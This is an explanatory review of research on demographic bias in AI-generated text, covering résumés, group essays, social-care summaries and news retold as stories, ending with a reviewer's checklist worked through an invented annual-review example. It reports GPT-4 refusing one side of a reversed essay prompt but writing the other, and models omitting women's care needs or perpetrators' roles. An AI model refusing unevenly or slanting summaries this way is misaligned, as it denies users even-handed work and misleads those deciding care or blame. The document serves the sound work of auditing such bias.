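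The classifier found little difference by ethnicity. It could not tell ChatGPT's résumés with German names from those with Turkish names, and it barely could for Gemini's. It did slightly better with the largest Qwen model, guessing correctly 56.6% of the time. This is a welcome result, but it covers only one country, one pair of ethnic groups and one kind of document.

Jeung, Jeon and colleagues (2025) found that language models' essays about groups were biased against men and White people. In *Large Language Models Still Exhibit Bias in Long Text*, they introduced the Long Text Fairness Test, a set of 11,948 prompts on topics such as leadership and creativity. They asked a model to explain why one group is better than another, then reversed the groups. GPT-4 refused to explain why men are better than women at solving problems through innovation, saying the question contained harmful stereotypes,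 but it wrote the essay when asked why women are better than men.

The test scores each essay from -1 to 2, where 2 means strong support for the group the prompt favours, 0 means a neutral answer, and -1 means taking the other group's side. All five models in the study favoured women over men, and Black, Asian and Latin people over White people. GPT-4o averaged 1.04 when the prompt claimed Black people were better than White people and 0.28 when it claimed the reverse. Jeung and colleagues describe the models as overprotective of disadvantaged groups.

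An answer that is overprotective of a group can still stereotype it. GPT-4's essay in praise of women began with their "emotional intelligence", the kind of communal compliment that does little to help a candidate in a reference.

### Why the results differ

| Study | What the models wrote | What the researchers measured | Result for men and women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and Chang | Biographies, reviews and letters from short prompts | Agentic and communal sentences | More agentic for men |
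| Le Jeune and colleagues | Stories | Traits that occur together | A few models gave women administrative jobs |
| van der Linden and colleagues | Worker profiles | Gender and race of the workers | Usually one gender per job, sometimes an unexpected one |
| Pauli and colleagues | Messages and arguments | 19 features of style | Warmer to women, more direct to men |
| Islam | Climate messages | Word choice, certainty, commands and verbs | More certain to men, otherwise mixed |
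| Leininger and colleagues | Résumés from full profiles | Word lists, and whether software can guess gender | No consistent gap in tone, but gender often guessable |
| Jeung and colleagues | Essays on why one group is better | Support for each group | Women favoured |

Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences between the tasks. A prompt for an essay on why men are better leaders states a prejudice openly, so a model trained to avoid prejudice can react to it, whereas a request for a message to a male coworker contains no such cue. The same model can therefore be overprotective in one task and rely on stereotypes in another. GPT-4o did both, favouring women in the essays but writing to them with less certainty in the climate messages.

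The German models were also given more information. Each profile came from a questionnaire on which applicants typically ticked about 95 answers about their skills and preferences. A résumé is also expected to list achievements, whoever the applicant is. Together with the smaller gap in letters written from fuller biographies, this suggests that a detailed prompt helps, but some models treated men and women differently even when they summarised long care records.

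The choice of measure could also hide a gap. Leininger and colleagues used word lists to look for agentic and communal language, the method that did very badly on Wan and Chang's sentences. A sentence-level classifier might have found differences that the lists missed. Their other method can exaggerate a gap, because software that can predict gender from a harmless noun will produce a strong signal where a human reader sees nothing unfair.

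The same set of profiles can support a claim of bias against women or in their favour, depending on how researchers analyse it. The language models in van der Linden and colleagues' study slightly over-represented women on average across all 41 occupations. But in a statistical model of the pooled results, centred on an occupation where 36% of workers are women, women were 6.1 percentage points below their actual share.

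Studies also disagree about how much bias varies between languages. Pauli and colleagues had GPT-5 Mini write in 16 languages and found much the same gender pattern in all of them, whereas the harmful associations in *StereoTales* varied greatly from language to language. The prompts may explain the difference. Pauli and colleagues kept every prompt in English and asked only for the reply in another language, while *StereoTales* used prompts written entirely in the other language, which may bring in more of its culture. The two studies also measured different things, and tone may vary less between languages than beliefs about immigrants or farmers do.

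Finally, models differ, even those from the same company, so a result for one is weak evidence about another. In the *StereoTales* stories, 60% of GPT-5.4's main characters were women, while 60% of GPT-5 Mini's were men.

### Associations in training text

Claims about how prompts affect a model rest on experiments, because outside researchers can change a prompt and see what happens. They can rarely change the text that a company used to train its model, so most claims about training are inferences. Pauli and colleagues do not examine causes in their study.

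The most common explanation is that models learn stereotypes from human writing. The evidence is indirect but fairly good. A quarter of the harmful links in *StereoTales* appeared in at least half of the models, which came from ten developers. Companies with different staff and aims would be unlikely to arrive at the same stereotypes independently, but they train on much of the same public text. The stereotypes also shifted with the language of the prompt, as we would expect if models had learned them from text in that language. The human biographies that Wan and Chang examined already described men in more agentic terms than women.

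A model that always picked the likeliest gender would describe every worker in a mostly male job as a man. That would account for much of the uniformity in the worker profiles, but it would not explain why women, who are 23% of chefs, are a majority in the chef profiles. Something else must be causing such results, whether in the training text or in later training. None of these studies retrained a model on altered text to find out.

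### The unmarked default person

Writers tend to mention a person's identity when it differs from what they expect readers to assume, as in "first female executive". Linguists call the assumed identity unmarked. A model trained on such text may treat one sort of person as the default and attach stereotypes mainly to people whose identity is mentioned.

Le Jeune and colleagues tested a prediction that fits this idea. For each language, they listed the identities its speakers would usually take for granted and those of protected minorities. Where the differences were statistically significant, prompting in a language generally reduced harmful associations about its majority groups and increased those about its minorities. This gives the pattern some experimental support, but the mechanism behind it is still an inference.

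Christians were an exception, because models produced more harmful associations about them in the seven languages where Christianity is the assumed religion. The researchers suggest that the word "Christian" brings to mind a particular stigmatised group, such as working-class Latin American immigrants in English. Another possibility, which nobody has tested, is that when a story prompt specifies a trait people would normally assume, such as being Christian or heterosexual, it implies that the trait matters. This might also explain why 14 of the 23 models disproportionately gave heterosexual characters little education.

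### Labels copied from the prompt

Sometimes the user supplies the stigmatising word. In *Opportunities and risks of large language models in digital interventions*, a review of research on AI in addiction care, de Vries and Schaub (2026) describe a study by Wang and colleagues (not the team that studied difference awareness) that tested several models on prompts about alcohol and drug use. The models often used labels such as "addict" and "alcoholic", especially when the prompt contained them. Changing the instructions made the labels less frequent but did not eliminate them.

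Direct evidence supports copying as a cause, but it only partly explains the differences. In the same review, de Vries and Schaub cite Hackl, who found that models often use person-first language for depression and anxiety, as in "a person with depression", but much less reliably for addiction. Sometimes the models introduced a stigmatising label that the user had not written.

In experiments by Mittal and colleagues, stigmatising AI-generated text made readers more punitive towards people with opioid addiction and less willing to support treatment. If a clinician pastes an old note containing "addict" into a prompt, the model may repeat the word in a document that many more people will read.

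### Instructions from users and operators

An operator is a company that builds a product on a model and gives the model standing instructions, which users usually cannot see. Those instructions could make the model's descriptions of people fairer or less fair. An operator could slant the text deliberately, as researchers did with a writing assistant in an essay experiment.

Prompts that ask models to be fair have had inconsistent results. In *StereoTales*, a prompt that forbade stereotypes tended to reduce harmful associations, while one that encouraged diverse and inclusive characters did no better than a neutral prompt. Wan and Chang told models to "display no biases in language agency across gender or race". Averaged over three kinds of text, this instruction cut their measure of bias by 40% in Llama 3, barely changed it in ChatGPT, and raised it by a quarter in Mistral.

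Some of the failures were overcorrections. Before the instruction, ChatGPT's reviews of White professors were slightly more agentic for men. Afterwards they were more agentic for women, and the gap was three times as large.

When Jeung and colleagues added "please do not rely on stereotypes" to their essay prompts, the unevenness between groups rose in all five models, though negligibly in Mixtral. The most extreme essays became less common in four of the five. The instruction seems to have made the essays less extreme in general, but not to the same degree for every group.

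These experiments show that instructions can change the result and a plausible instruction can make it worse. But they all used the researchers' own prompts, so they do not show how much of the bias in a commercial product comes from its operator's instructions.

### Uneven caution from safety training

After a model's initial training, developers usually train it further to refuse harmful requests and avoid offensive answers. If this further training concentrates on prejudice against women and minorities, the model may learn to be careful about those groups but not about others.

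The lopsided essays fit this explanation, and so do some of the worker profiles. Van der Linden and colleagues connect Gemini's large numbers of women engineers and software developers with reports that Google had tuned it towards diversity. The harm ratings in *StereoTales* also fit. When the researchers asked the 23 models to rate the links, the models rated gender stereotypes as slightly more harmful than the British raters did, and stereotypes about income, education, age, religion and immigration as slightly less harmful. The differences were only about 0.1 to 0.3 points on a five-point scale, and a different panel of raters might have changed them.

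In the one direct experiment on training, Jeung and colleagues further trained Llama 3 on 2,000 examples, half about women and half about men, that paired a disrespectful question with an answer rejecting its premise. The gap between men and women in its essays fell by 34.6%. This shows that balanced training can reduce uneven caution, but not that earlier safety training caused it. Testing that would require comparing the same model before and after safety training, which none of these studies did.

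Safety training is unlikely to explain why language models write warmer messages to women. Pauli and colleagues deliberately chose models with different amounts of safety training, and all of them wrote more warmly to women.

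## What changes when a model summarises or retells a record?

A model that works from a full record needs to invent much less than one given only a name and a job title, but it still chooses which facts to keep and how to word them. In an experiment where models summarised care notes about older people, one model made women's needs sound milder than men's. In another, models that turned news articles into stories sometimes made it unclear who had caused a harm. A check for false statements would have missed much of the problem in both experiments.

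### Care notes about 617 older people

Rickman began with "pen portraits", short accounts in which social workers describe what a person needs at the time of an assessment. The records came from a London council and covered 3,046 older people. Rickman kept only portraits of 200 to 500 words, because the computer running the models didn't have enough memory for longer ones.

Llama 3 made the gender-swapped versions. It first corrected each portrait's spelling and punctuation, then rewrote the corrected copy with the gender changed, so that "an older lady" with dementia became "an older gentleman". Rickman discarded any pair whose sentences no longer matched in number and length. That left 617 pairs, 361 of them originally about women and 256 about men. The people's average age was 82.5.

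Four models then summarised both versions of every portrait: Gemma and Llama 3, which were new in 2024, and Google's T5 and Meta's BART, both from 2019. Each model produced summaries at six different length limits, giving 29,616 summaries, or 14,808 pairs. Press reports mistakenly gave the number of pairs as 29,616, both in LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025), a press release from the London School of Economics, where Rickman works, and in the Guardian's *AI tools used by English councils downplay women’s health issues, study finds* (2025).

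Gemma's summaries used some words far more often for one gender, although the two versions of each portrait used them equally often.

| Word in Gemma's summaries | Times used for women | Times used for men |
|---|---|---|
| complex | 105 | 167 |
| unable | 276 | 373 |
| disabled | 1 | 18 |
| despite | 753 | 478 |
| text | 5,042 | 2,726 |

The gap for the word "text" arose because Gemma often opened a woman's summary by describing the document ("The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs") and a man's by describing the man ("Mr Smith has care needs"). Describing the document can leave out information about the person. Gemma described one man as having a complex medical history and needing a high level of care. For the woman, it listed the topics in her notes, including mobility, toileting and personal care, without saying how she was managing with any of them.

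In another pair, the man is described as living alone with "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". The woman's summary, from the same notes, is "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care." Both could be true of someone who walks badly but can wash and dress without help. But a manager deciding whom to visit first would probably choose the man. In a third pair, the man needed reassessment after "a serious fall and fractured bone in his neck", while the woman's summary mentioned only her "current situation and her healthcare needs".

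Rickman chose these pairs as illustrations, and the average gap was much smaller. Words about physical health appeared 15,065 times in Gemma's summaries of men and 14,391 times in its summaries of women, a difference of about 5%. The difference for mental health was about 8%. Gemma also used "able" more often for men (848 times to 689), so it seems to have written more directly about what the men could and couldn't do, rather than simply making men sound helpless and women capable.

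### Why the more positive summaries may do more harm

Two sentiment programs, which score how positive or negative a text sounds, rated Gemma's summaries of women as more positive than its summaries of men. Councils allocate care according to need, so a summary that mentions fewer illnesses and more independence could lead to a person getting less help, even if it sounds more positive. Someone who checked only for negative language would have missed this risk and concluded that Gemma was biased against men.

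The scores are weak evidence. The gap was 0.042 on one program's scale from 0 to 1 and 0.007 on the other's. The two programs barely agreed, with a correlation of 0.09, where 1 would be perfect agreement. One tended to rate longer summaries as more positive and the other as more negative. Rickman tried a third program on the original portraits and dropped it because it scored the male and female versions differently even though only the gender had changed. The word counts and the pairs of sentences are a better guide to what Gemma did.

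### Omission or invention?

Rickman found only 18 invented diagnoses across all four models, 11 of them in summaries of women, so the differences between Gemma's summaries of men and women came mostly from what it left out.

The search covered only medical terms, but a summary can also be unfair to someone by including a harsh judgement. BART summarised both a man and a woman as repeatedly stating that they could support themselves, but added only for the woman that she "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs". BART used "unwise" 12 times for women and 5 times for men, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Rickman points out that even one such sentence could change how a care worker acts.

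### Would other models do the same?

Llama 3 used words about physical health almost equally often for women (13,696 times) and men (13,618 times). It had also written the clean and swapped portraits, so it was summarising text it had already processed. But the clean copies were almost identical to the originals, so this probably made little difference.

When Rickman repeated the test on about 400 invented case notes, Gemma again showed gender differences and Llama 3 again showed none. But Rickman mentions other research that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised material from Wikipedia, so a model that shows no gender bias on care notes may still show it on other material.

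Gemma and Llama 3 were small models even in 2024, with 7 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Google told the Guardian that Rickman had tested the first generation of Gemma, that the third was already out and should perform better, and that nobody had said the model was suitable for medical purposes. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the test on a newer Gemma.

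It is also unclear whether any council used Gemma. LSE reported that more than half of England's local authorities use language models to support social workers, but did not name the models. In *Scribe and prejudice?*, Parker (2026) describes a rapid rollout of AI transcription tools in social work and warns that the consequences could be serious if nobody reviews the output properly.

Rickman compared texts and did not observe care decisions, so the claim that a milder summary leads to less care is an inference. It is reasonable, because a summary is most useful to a manager who doesn't know the case. A visit to Mrs Smith would correct some false impressions, but Rickman thinks it would be optimistic to expect a visit to correct all of them.

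### Tests on other kinds of record

In the closest newer test, *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) built about a thousand résumés from the US Department of Labor's standard descriptions of work tasks. They gave each résumé eight names in turn, which suggested different combinations of race and gender. Four models, including later versions of Llama and Gemma, wrote nearly a million summaries. Each summary had three factual sentences and a fourth on how well the applicant suited a particular job.

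The facts hardly changed with the name. The wording of the fourth sentence varied slightly, mostly in a minority of extreme cases, and no group consistently fared better. To allow for chance, Nghiem and colleagues ran every prompt twice, and changing the name altered the wording a little more than rerunning the prompt did. A woman could therefore get a worse summary because of her name even if women did no worse on average, and an audit that compared only group averages would miss this. The researchers instructed the models to use neutral pronouns and keep to the résumé, which may have suppressed differences that a looser instruction would allow.

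In *Discrimination by LLMs*, Huijzer and Chen (2025) found almost no bias in summaries by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They used 70 texts describing requests, such as for a loan or a visa, with arguments on both sides, and varied the applicant's age, gender and background. They then removed those details from the summaries and had the models decide each request from what was left. The decisions hardly varied with the removed details, apart from some differences by age with GPT-3.5 in English.

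However, the same models favoured women, younger people and African Americans when they decided the requests directly, so a model can favour some groups in its decisions even when its summaries treat them evenly. The original texts averaged only 120 words, so the models had little to omit when summarising.

A longer record gives a model more to leave out. The models in *Whose Story Gets Told?* summarised one part of each life-story interview, averaging about 3,500 words. One man described doing well academically and then falling into addiction, which he connected with his family. A model's summary left out his academic success and presented his entire life as revolving around addiction. In another interview, a Black participant described growing up with few positive experiences of white people, and a model summarised this as "hatred for white people". Psychology researchers who had read a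 sample of the interviews in full also noticed that summaries omitted events, including a brother's death and a woman's account of being molested as a child.

These examples don't establish unequal treatment, because the interviews came from different people with different lives. The researchers came closer to a swap test by adding the speaker's race and gender to the prompt and comparing the summaries with ones generated without that information. When the prompt identified the speaker as a Black man, all three models became less likely to list growth or self-awareness among his values. Many of the shifts were small, and the researchers accept that some of the models may still be good enough to use.

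A model can also slant a summary no matter who it is about. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), most models changed the framing of an interview or product review in 14.5% to 16% of their summaries. Microsoft's small Phi-3 model did so in 34.5%.

Pastorino and Moosavi's *Frame In, Frame Out* (2025) examined one-sentence summaries of BBC articles written by 27 older systems and by humans. Many of the larger models, including GPT-4, slanted their summaries more often than the human writers did. In one case, the human summary reported that a study had found donkey, water buffalo and goat meat in South African burgers and sausages. A model wrote of "a growing scandal over the sale of meat products that contain animals". This version omits the study and the types of animal, and the phrase "growing scandal" suggests how readers should feel about the news.

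The study's definition of slant was broad, since about 53% of the human writers' summaries of political news also counted as slanted. Three OpenAI models produced most of the labels, although their labels matched an expert's fairly well on a sample of 320.

### From summary to story

News articles often report that one person harmed another, so a retelling can change who appears responsible. *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?* (Park, Yang and Vaniushkina, 2026) tested this with 2,000 English-language articles on subjects from sport and trade to massacres. The study used three recent small models: GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5.

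All three models summarised every article at a little over half its length. For each article, one of the three then retold it as a story of about 200 words in the voice of an assigned narrator. The twelve narrators included a victim, a perpetrator, a bereaved relative, a journalist and a neutral observer. The researchers instructed the models not to invent facts. The models refused to write 74 of the stories, and 72 of the refusals came from Claude. The researchers released the texts and verdicts as a collection called ReTold-2k.

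The same three models served as judges, and each text went to the two that hadn't written it. A judge compared the text with the article and looked for six kinds of distortion. For each one it found, it decided whether the narrator's viewpoint justified the change. For example, a victim telling the story may leave out something she couldn't have known. But under the judges' instructions, no narrator's viewpoint could justify changing who did what to whom.

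The table shows how often the judges found an unjustified distortion, averaged over the three of them.

| Distortion | What changes | Summaries | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanishing Actor | The person who did the harm disappears from the act | 1.4% | 8.3% |
| Causal Fading | A stated cause becomes a mere sequence of events | 2.4% | 16.9% |
| Role Reversal | The perpetrator and the victim change places | 0% | 1.2% |
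| Claim Laundering | A claim loses its source and becomes plain fact | 44.9% | 34.0% |
| Selective Omission | Important content is missing beyond what the length requires | 43.7% | 32.9% |
| Invented Addition | New facts or judgements appear | 41.7% | 54.6% |

Three accountability distortions, Vanishing Actor, Causal Fading and Role Reversal, were rare in summaries. Vanishing Actor was about six times as common in stories as in summaries, and Causal Fading was about seven times as common.

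One of the articles reported the arrest of a man in Cagliari, Italy. According to the article, he persuaded his former partner to come to his home and then allegedly raped her. When GPT-5.4 mini retold this as a neutral observer, it wrote that the man invited the woman over, they talked, and the conversation "escalated into an alleged sexual assault". This wording makes the conversation the subject and no longer identifies the man as the alleged attacker.

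The sentence is in the active voice, so a search for passives would have missed the problem. Overall, the stories had fewer passives than the articles (6.5% of verbs versus 13.5%).

The judges found more Claim Laundering, or lost attribution, in the summaries than in the stories, partly because they could excuse a dropped source in a narrator's account but never in a summary. By a simple count, though, the summaries named sources more often, with 0.65 source-naming phrases per hundred words against 0.28 in the stories. The exact rate of 45% means little because the judges varied greatly in how strictly they applied this category, but it is still worrying for anyone who uses a model to condense case notes, where it often matters who made an allegation.

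Park and colleagues conclude that how much freedom the task gives the model matters more than how grave the event is. Even for neutral events such as sport and trade, at least one judge flagged an accountability distortion in 23.5% of stories and 6.0% of summaries. For the gravest events, the figures were 40.0% and 9.5%.

But the stories differed from the summaries in more than having a narrator. They were shorter, averaging 194 words compared with 304, and the prompt asked for a style vivid enough to illustrate in four pictures. The tighter length limit or the demand for vividness could explain some of the increase, and the experiment can't separate their effects from that of having a narrator.

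### How an unfair retelling can pass a fact check

A common way to check a text is to split it into separate claims and compare each one with the source. This works well for altered facts but badly when the text leaves out a person or a causal link, because there may be no false claim to find, as in the Cagliari passage, which doesn't contradict the article.

Park and colleagues ran a check of this kind on the 1,445 stories that were not about neutral events and found contradictions in 883 of them. The other 562 did not contradict the article, but at least one judge flagged an accountability distortion in 34.0% of them (about 191 stories). Two judges agreed on a distortion in only 27 (about 5%).

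Many of Gemma's care summaries would pass even a stricter check that required support for every statement, because the notes support "healthcare needs" as a description of someone with a fractured neck. A reviewer can find the fault only by starting from the notes and looking for what the summary leaves out.

### Whose responsibility became lighter

The judges also recorded whether a distortion made the perpetrator look more or less responsible. Of the 813 accountability distortions where they could tell, 548 (67.4%) made the perpetrator look less responsible. Many of these came from stories in the perpetrator's own voice, where some excuses are to be expected, but the share is still 66.5% without those stories.

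Distortions were most lenient toward the perpetrator when the narrator was a neutral observer, reducing the perpetrator's responsibility 35 times and increasing it twice. When victims narrated, the split was nearly even, at 65 to 58. Bereaved relatives were the only narrators whose distortions clearly increased the blame more often than they reduced it, by 44 to 30.

The result for neutral observers matters most for official writing, because case notes and incident reports use a similar voice. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not test why it happened. The reason may be that a model writing in an impartial voice avoids linking a suspect to an unproven act. Such caution is often right, but the word "allegedly" already provides it, so a writer can keep the suspect in the sentence.

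### How far the judges agreed

All these rates depend on the model judges' verdicts, which often differed. For accountability distortions that involved the perpetrator, two judges' verdicts on the same text differed 65.9% of the time, compared with only 2.7% for other accountability questions.

Part of this contrast may come from how the researchers counted. A judge named the perpetrator as the target only after flagging a distortion, so the second group probably includes every text where neither judge flagged one. The judges agree on those texts by definition. Even so, a 65.9% disagreement rate is high for the cases that matter most.

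The three authors then relabelled 50 of the disputed cases without seeing the judges' verdicts or one another's answers. In 32 of these cases, the judges had disagreed about whether a distortion had occurred, and the authors were unanimous on 13. In the other 18, both judges had seen a distortion but disagreed about whether the narrator's viewpoint justified it, and the authors were unanimous on only 2. One author thought 15 of these 18 changes were justified, while another thought 12 were not.

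The authors' agreement score, where 0 is the level expected by chance, was 0.38 on the cases where the judges had disputed whether a distortion occurred and -0.07 on those where they had disputed whether it was justified. Park and colleagues describe the authors as converging on whether a distortion had occurred, which is generous for 13 cases out of 32. But all these cases had already divided the judges, so people would probably agree more often on an ordinary sample.

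The judges agree too little to establish how many of the stories that pass a fact check are unfair. The 34.0% figure includes every story flagged by either judge, so one overly strict judge can inflate it, while the 5% figure includes only stories flagged by both, so one lenient judge can lower it. Human readers could have helped by checking a random sample of the stories, but the authors relabelled only disputed cases.

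The comparison between stories and summaries is much more reliable, because a strict judge is strict about both. Each judge found distortions in stories at a rate at least 3.4 times its rate for summaries. Two judges agreed on a distortion in 6.4% of stories and 0.4% of summaries.

The finding about lighter blame is less secure than that comparison because it is based on counts of individual judges' flags, and two judges can find the same fault but disagree about whom it favours. For example, one article described how police had removed criminals' malware from infected computers. Both judges thought the story had weakened a causal link, but one thought this made the criminals look worse and the other thought it made no difference to them.

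## How can a reviewer check a single passage?

A text can pass a fact check after a person or a cause has dropped out of it, as some of the retold news stories did. To catch such gaps, a reviewer has to compare the text with its source record in both directions, and then ask some questions about fairness that the record alone can't settle. The following procedure puts these checks in order:

1. Mark every claim and judgement about the person.
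2. Trace each one to the source record.
3. List what the record contains that the passage omits.
4. Restore who acted and who made each claim.
5. Ask whether the reader needs each identity detail.
6. Run a swap test.
7. Compare the passage with a description of a similar person.
8. Reread the passage for overall proportion.

Here is an invented example. Ana works in a company's finance department, and a model has drafted a sentence for her annual review from her manager's notes. According to the notes, Ana led a billing migration, which means moving customers' accounts to a new billing system. It finished two weeks late because a supplier was late. She trained three new staff, and she drew two complaints about the tone of her emails. The draft reads:

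> Despite struggling with deadlines, Ana is a warm colleague who supported the billing migration, though her abrasive style has caused conflict.

A busy manager might well approve this because it reads smoothly, it mixes praise with criticism, and most of it has some connection to the notes.

### Mark the claims

The reviewer first underlines everything a reader could take as information about Ana, good or bad. Some of it is easy to miss because of the grammar. The sentence states outright that Ana is warm, that she supported the migration and that her style has caused conflict. But it takes for granted that she struggles with deadlines and has an abrasive style, so a reader may not stop to question either claim.

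Writers can also make a claim by putting two things side by side. *The Editors' Codebook* (Editors' Code of Practice Committee, 2026), a handbook for British journalists, describes a complaint against the *Herne Bay Gazette*. The paper ran the headline "Boozy trip just days before teen locked up" with a photograph of a teenager holding a wine glass. The photograph was taken before a court jailed her for causing death by dangerous driving and for drink-driving. Her mother said the glass held Coca-Cola. The press regulator, IPSO, upheld the complaint because the headline and picture together clearly suggested that the girl had drunk alcohol, which the picture did not show.

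### Trace each claim to the record

Next, the reviewer finds the place in the notes that each claim came from and writes it down beside the claim.

| Words in the draft | What the notes contain |
|---|---|
| "struggling with deadlines" | One project, two weeks late because a supplier was late |
| "warm colleague" | Nothing |
| "supported the billing migration" | She led it |
| "abrasive style" | Two complaints about the tone of her emails |
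| "has caused conflict" | The same two complaints, and no mention of a conflict |

Tracing exposes a fault in every row. "Struggling with deadlines" presents one late project as a habit and blames Ana for it. "Abrasive style" presents some emails as a trait. An old table from the American Psychological Association (APA), in *Writing Clearly and Concisely*, corrects this sort of phrase by replacing "The client's behavior was typically female" with a sentence that specifies the behaviour. For Ana, that would mean mentioning the emails.

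The word "warm" does Ana no obvious harm, but a manager who relied on it would be relying on something the model made up. Wikipedia's policy on biographies of living persons, in its May 2024 version, requires editors to immediately remove contentious claims that lack a good source, "whether the material is negative, positive, neutral, or just questionable", though few people would find "warm" contentious.

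"Supported" is the easiest fault to miss because it could be true. A reviewer catches it by asking which verb a person would have chosen after reading the notes.

Tracing a claim to the record doesn't show whether the record is right. The Editors' Code of Practice Committee describes a newspaper that relied on a police press release to report as fact that a man had "used blackmail", although the charges listed in the same release did not include blackmail. IPSO found that the paper had failed to take care, given how serious the claim was. A reviewer who finds a contradiction in the record should therefore ask about it before deciding which version to accept.

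A record can also be slanted without contradicting itself. If Ana's manager writes down complaints about women's emails and forgets complaints about men's, a faithful summary of the notes will still be unfair to her. A reviewer in an office usually has only those notes. Wikipedia's editors have some protection against slanted records, because they rely mainly on published secondary sources and must not use court records or other public documents to support claims about a living person.

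### List what the passage omits

The reviewer now works from the notes to the draft and lists whatever is missing. Four things are:

- A supplier caused the delay.
- The migration is finished.
- Ana trained three new staff.
- The complaints were about emails, and there were two of them.

The draft has room for some of this, since it spends five words on "is a warm colleague who". But every summary omits something, so the reviewer can ask whether a missing fact would change what the reader thinks of the person or does next. The fact about the supplier clearly would, because without it the delay looks like Ana's doing. The training would too, since it is one of her two achievements.

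Listing every fact in a long record is slow. When there is no time to list them all, the reviewer can start with the facts that matter to the decision. For an annual review, these would be what the person was responsible for, what the results were and what caused any failures.

Wikipedia's policy on biographies of living persons is that an article reporting an allegation against someone should also report that person's denial, if there is one. The notes do not record Ana's response to the complaints, so the reviewer can't add one. The reviewer may want to ask the manager whether anybody spoke to her.

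### Restore who acted and who made each claim

For each event, the reviewer asks who did it, and for each criticism, who made it. In Ana's case, the supplier was late, Ana led the migration, and somebody complained about her emails. The reviewer has already found by tracing that the draft misstates or omits the first two facts. At this step, the reviewer also finds that "her abrasive style has caused conflict" omits who complained and presents their opinion of her emails as a fact about her character.

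The notes don't identify who complained. Both complaints may have come from the same person, who could be a customer, a colleague or someone Ana had just told off for a late invoice. The evidence supports only "two complaints about the tone of her emails", so the reviewer should not guess who made them.

Britain's Editors' Code similarly requires the press to distinguish clearly between comment, conjecture and fact. Wikipedia's policy on biographies of living persons gives the example of a politician whom newspapers accuse of an affair. If the allegation is important enough to include, the article should state only that the politician "was alleged to have had the affair".

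A passage can also mislead when it quotes a genuine document. In another ruling, IPSO upheld a complaint about a *Daily Telegraph* story based on a memorandum about a conversation involving Nicola Sturgeon, then Scotland's first minister. The newspaper had confirmed that the memorandum was authentic. But the memorandum was at best a second-hand account, given a week after the conversation, and the newspaper had published it as fact without contacting the people involved. Case files contain many documents like this, such as a social worker's note of what a neighbour said a child had told her. A summary of such a document should make clear whose account it is reporting.

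### Ask whether the reader needs each identity detail

The draft about Ana includes no age, religion, health condition or family details, so the reviewer finds no fault at this step and only has to check her name. *Naming conventions*, guidance from the European Union's gender equality institute (EIGE), advises writers to use the same conventions for a woman as for a man. If the company's reviews of men begin "Mr Ellis", the reviewer should change "Ana" to "Ms" and her surname.

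When a passage does mention such a detail, the reviewer needs a reason for it in the purpose of the text. The Editors' Code of Practice Committee gives a clear example, a court report headlined "Man with one leg had child porn". The newspaper immediately accepted that the man's disability was irrelevant. IPSO called the reference discriminatory even though the words were not insulting. It did not object to the photograph of him leaving court, which showed his disability, because court reports normally include such a picture.

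A story about money missing from a charity fundraiser mentioned that a woman involved had won a place on a pilots' course "despite using a wheelchair for a bone condition". She complained that her disability had nothing to do with the fundraiser. IPSO called the question "finely balanced" but found no breach, because she had built a public profile around both her disability and the fundraiser, and because the detail came from earlier coverage she had consented to.

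A reviewer following the steps above would probably still change that sentence, because "despite" implies that a wheelchair user would not normally win such a place. A detail may belong in a text even if the wording around it is unfair, so the reviewer should check the two separately.

If the detail stays, the reviewer then decides what to call it. In a checklist for social media posts, the BBC tells staff to ask people how they want their identity described, or to look at their recent public posts if asking isn't possible.

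### Swap the name, then find a real comparison

A reviewer can do a quick swap test by reading the draft aloud with "Adam" and "his" in place of "Ana" and "her". If "Adam is a warm colleague who supported the billing migration" sounds odd, the reviewer may notice a word they had missed. But this tests the reviewer's own expectations, not the model's behaviour.

To test the model, the reviewer has to change the name and pronouns in the notes and generate a new draft with the same instructions. The new draft might read "Adam led the billing migration, which a supplier delayed, though his emails can be blunt." It says Adam "led" where Ana's draft said "supported", which is linguistic bias if it keeps happening. Only Adam's draft mentions the supplier, which would be inclusion bias. Adam's draft also uses "blunt", a milder word than the "abrasive" in Ana's.

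Even if the model wrote the same sentence about Adam, "supported" would still be the wrong verb for Ana, because she led the project.

Next, the reviewer should compare the passage with a description of a real person who has a similar record. Perhaps a colleague, Tom, ran a payroll project that also finished late because of a supplier, and his review reads "Tom delivered the payroll project after a supplier delay." The reviewer should then ask why Ana "struggled" and Tom "delivered". The difference may come from the notes behind each review, so the reviewer should read Tom's notes too, if company rules allow it. Unlike a swap test, this comparison can reveal that a manager writes different notes about men and women.

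Writing Explained's *AP Style Women* contains a version of this step, restating a rule from the Associated Press news agency that writers should use the same standards for men and women when deciding whether to mention looks or family. One of its examples of what to avoid is "Golda Meir, a doughty grandmother, told the Egyptians today", which invites comparison with how newspapers introduce prime ministers who are grandfathers.

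### Reread for proportion

Finally, the reviewer reads the whole passage as a stranger would and considers what impression it gives of Ana. Of the draft's 21 words, 11 are about her faults. Those words open and close the sentence, while her main achievement comes in the middle and has the wrong verb. The notes list two achievements, two complaints and one delay that was not her fault. The reviewer notices the problem with "despite" and "though" last, because neither word is false on its own. Together they turn the sentence into an argument about whether Ana's good points outweigh her bad ones. A fair version would begin with the migration she led.

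This step matters even when every claim can be traced to a source. "Ana drew two complaints about the tone of her emails" is accurate, specific and properly attributed, but an annual review containing only that sentence would be unfair.

Wikipedia's policy on biographies of living persons applies the same kind of check to whole articles. Editors should avoid both understatement and overstatement, give no viewpoint disproportionate space, and keep the structure and headings broadly neutral. They may not leave a biography unbalanced in the hope that somebody will fix it later, because the imbalance could harm the person in the meantime. The *APA 7 Bias Free Language Guidelines* compares rereading for prejudice to proofreading for spelling. Prejudice is harder to check than spelling, though, because two careful reviewers could disagree about how much space two complaints deserve.

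### Why one swapped pair proves little

Ana's and Adam's drafts could differ for several reasons other than gender. The most common is chance, since a model's wording varies between runs. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of models that assess how urgently emergency patients need care, cites earlier research which found that models do not always produce the same output even at the setting that is supposed to remove randomness.

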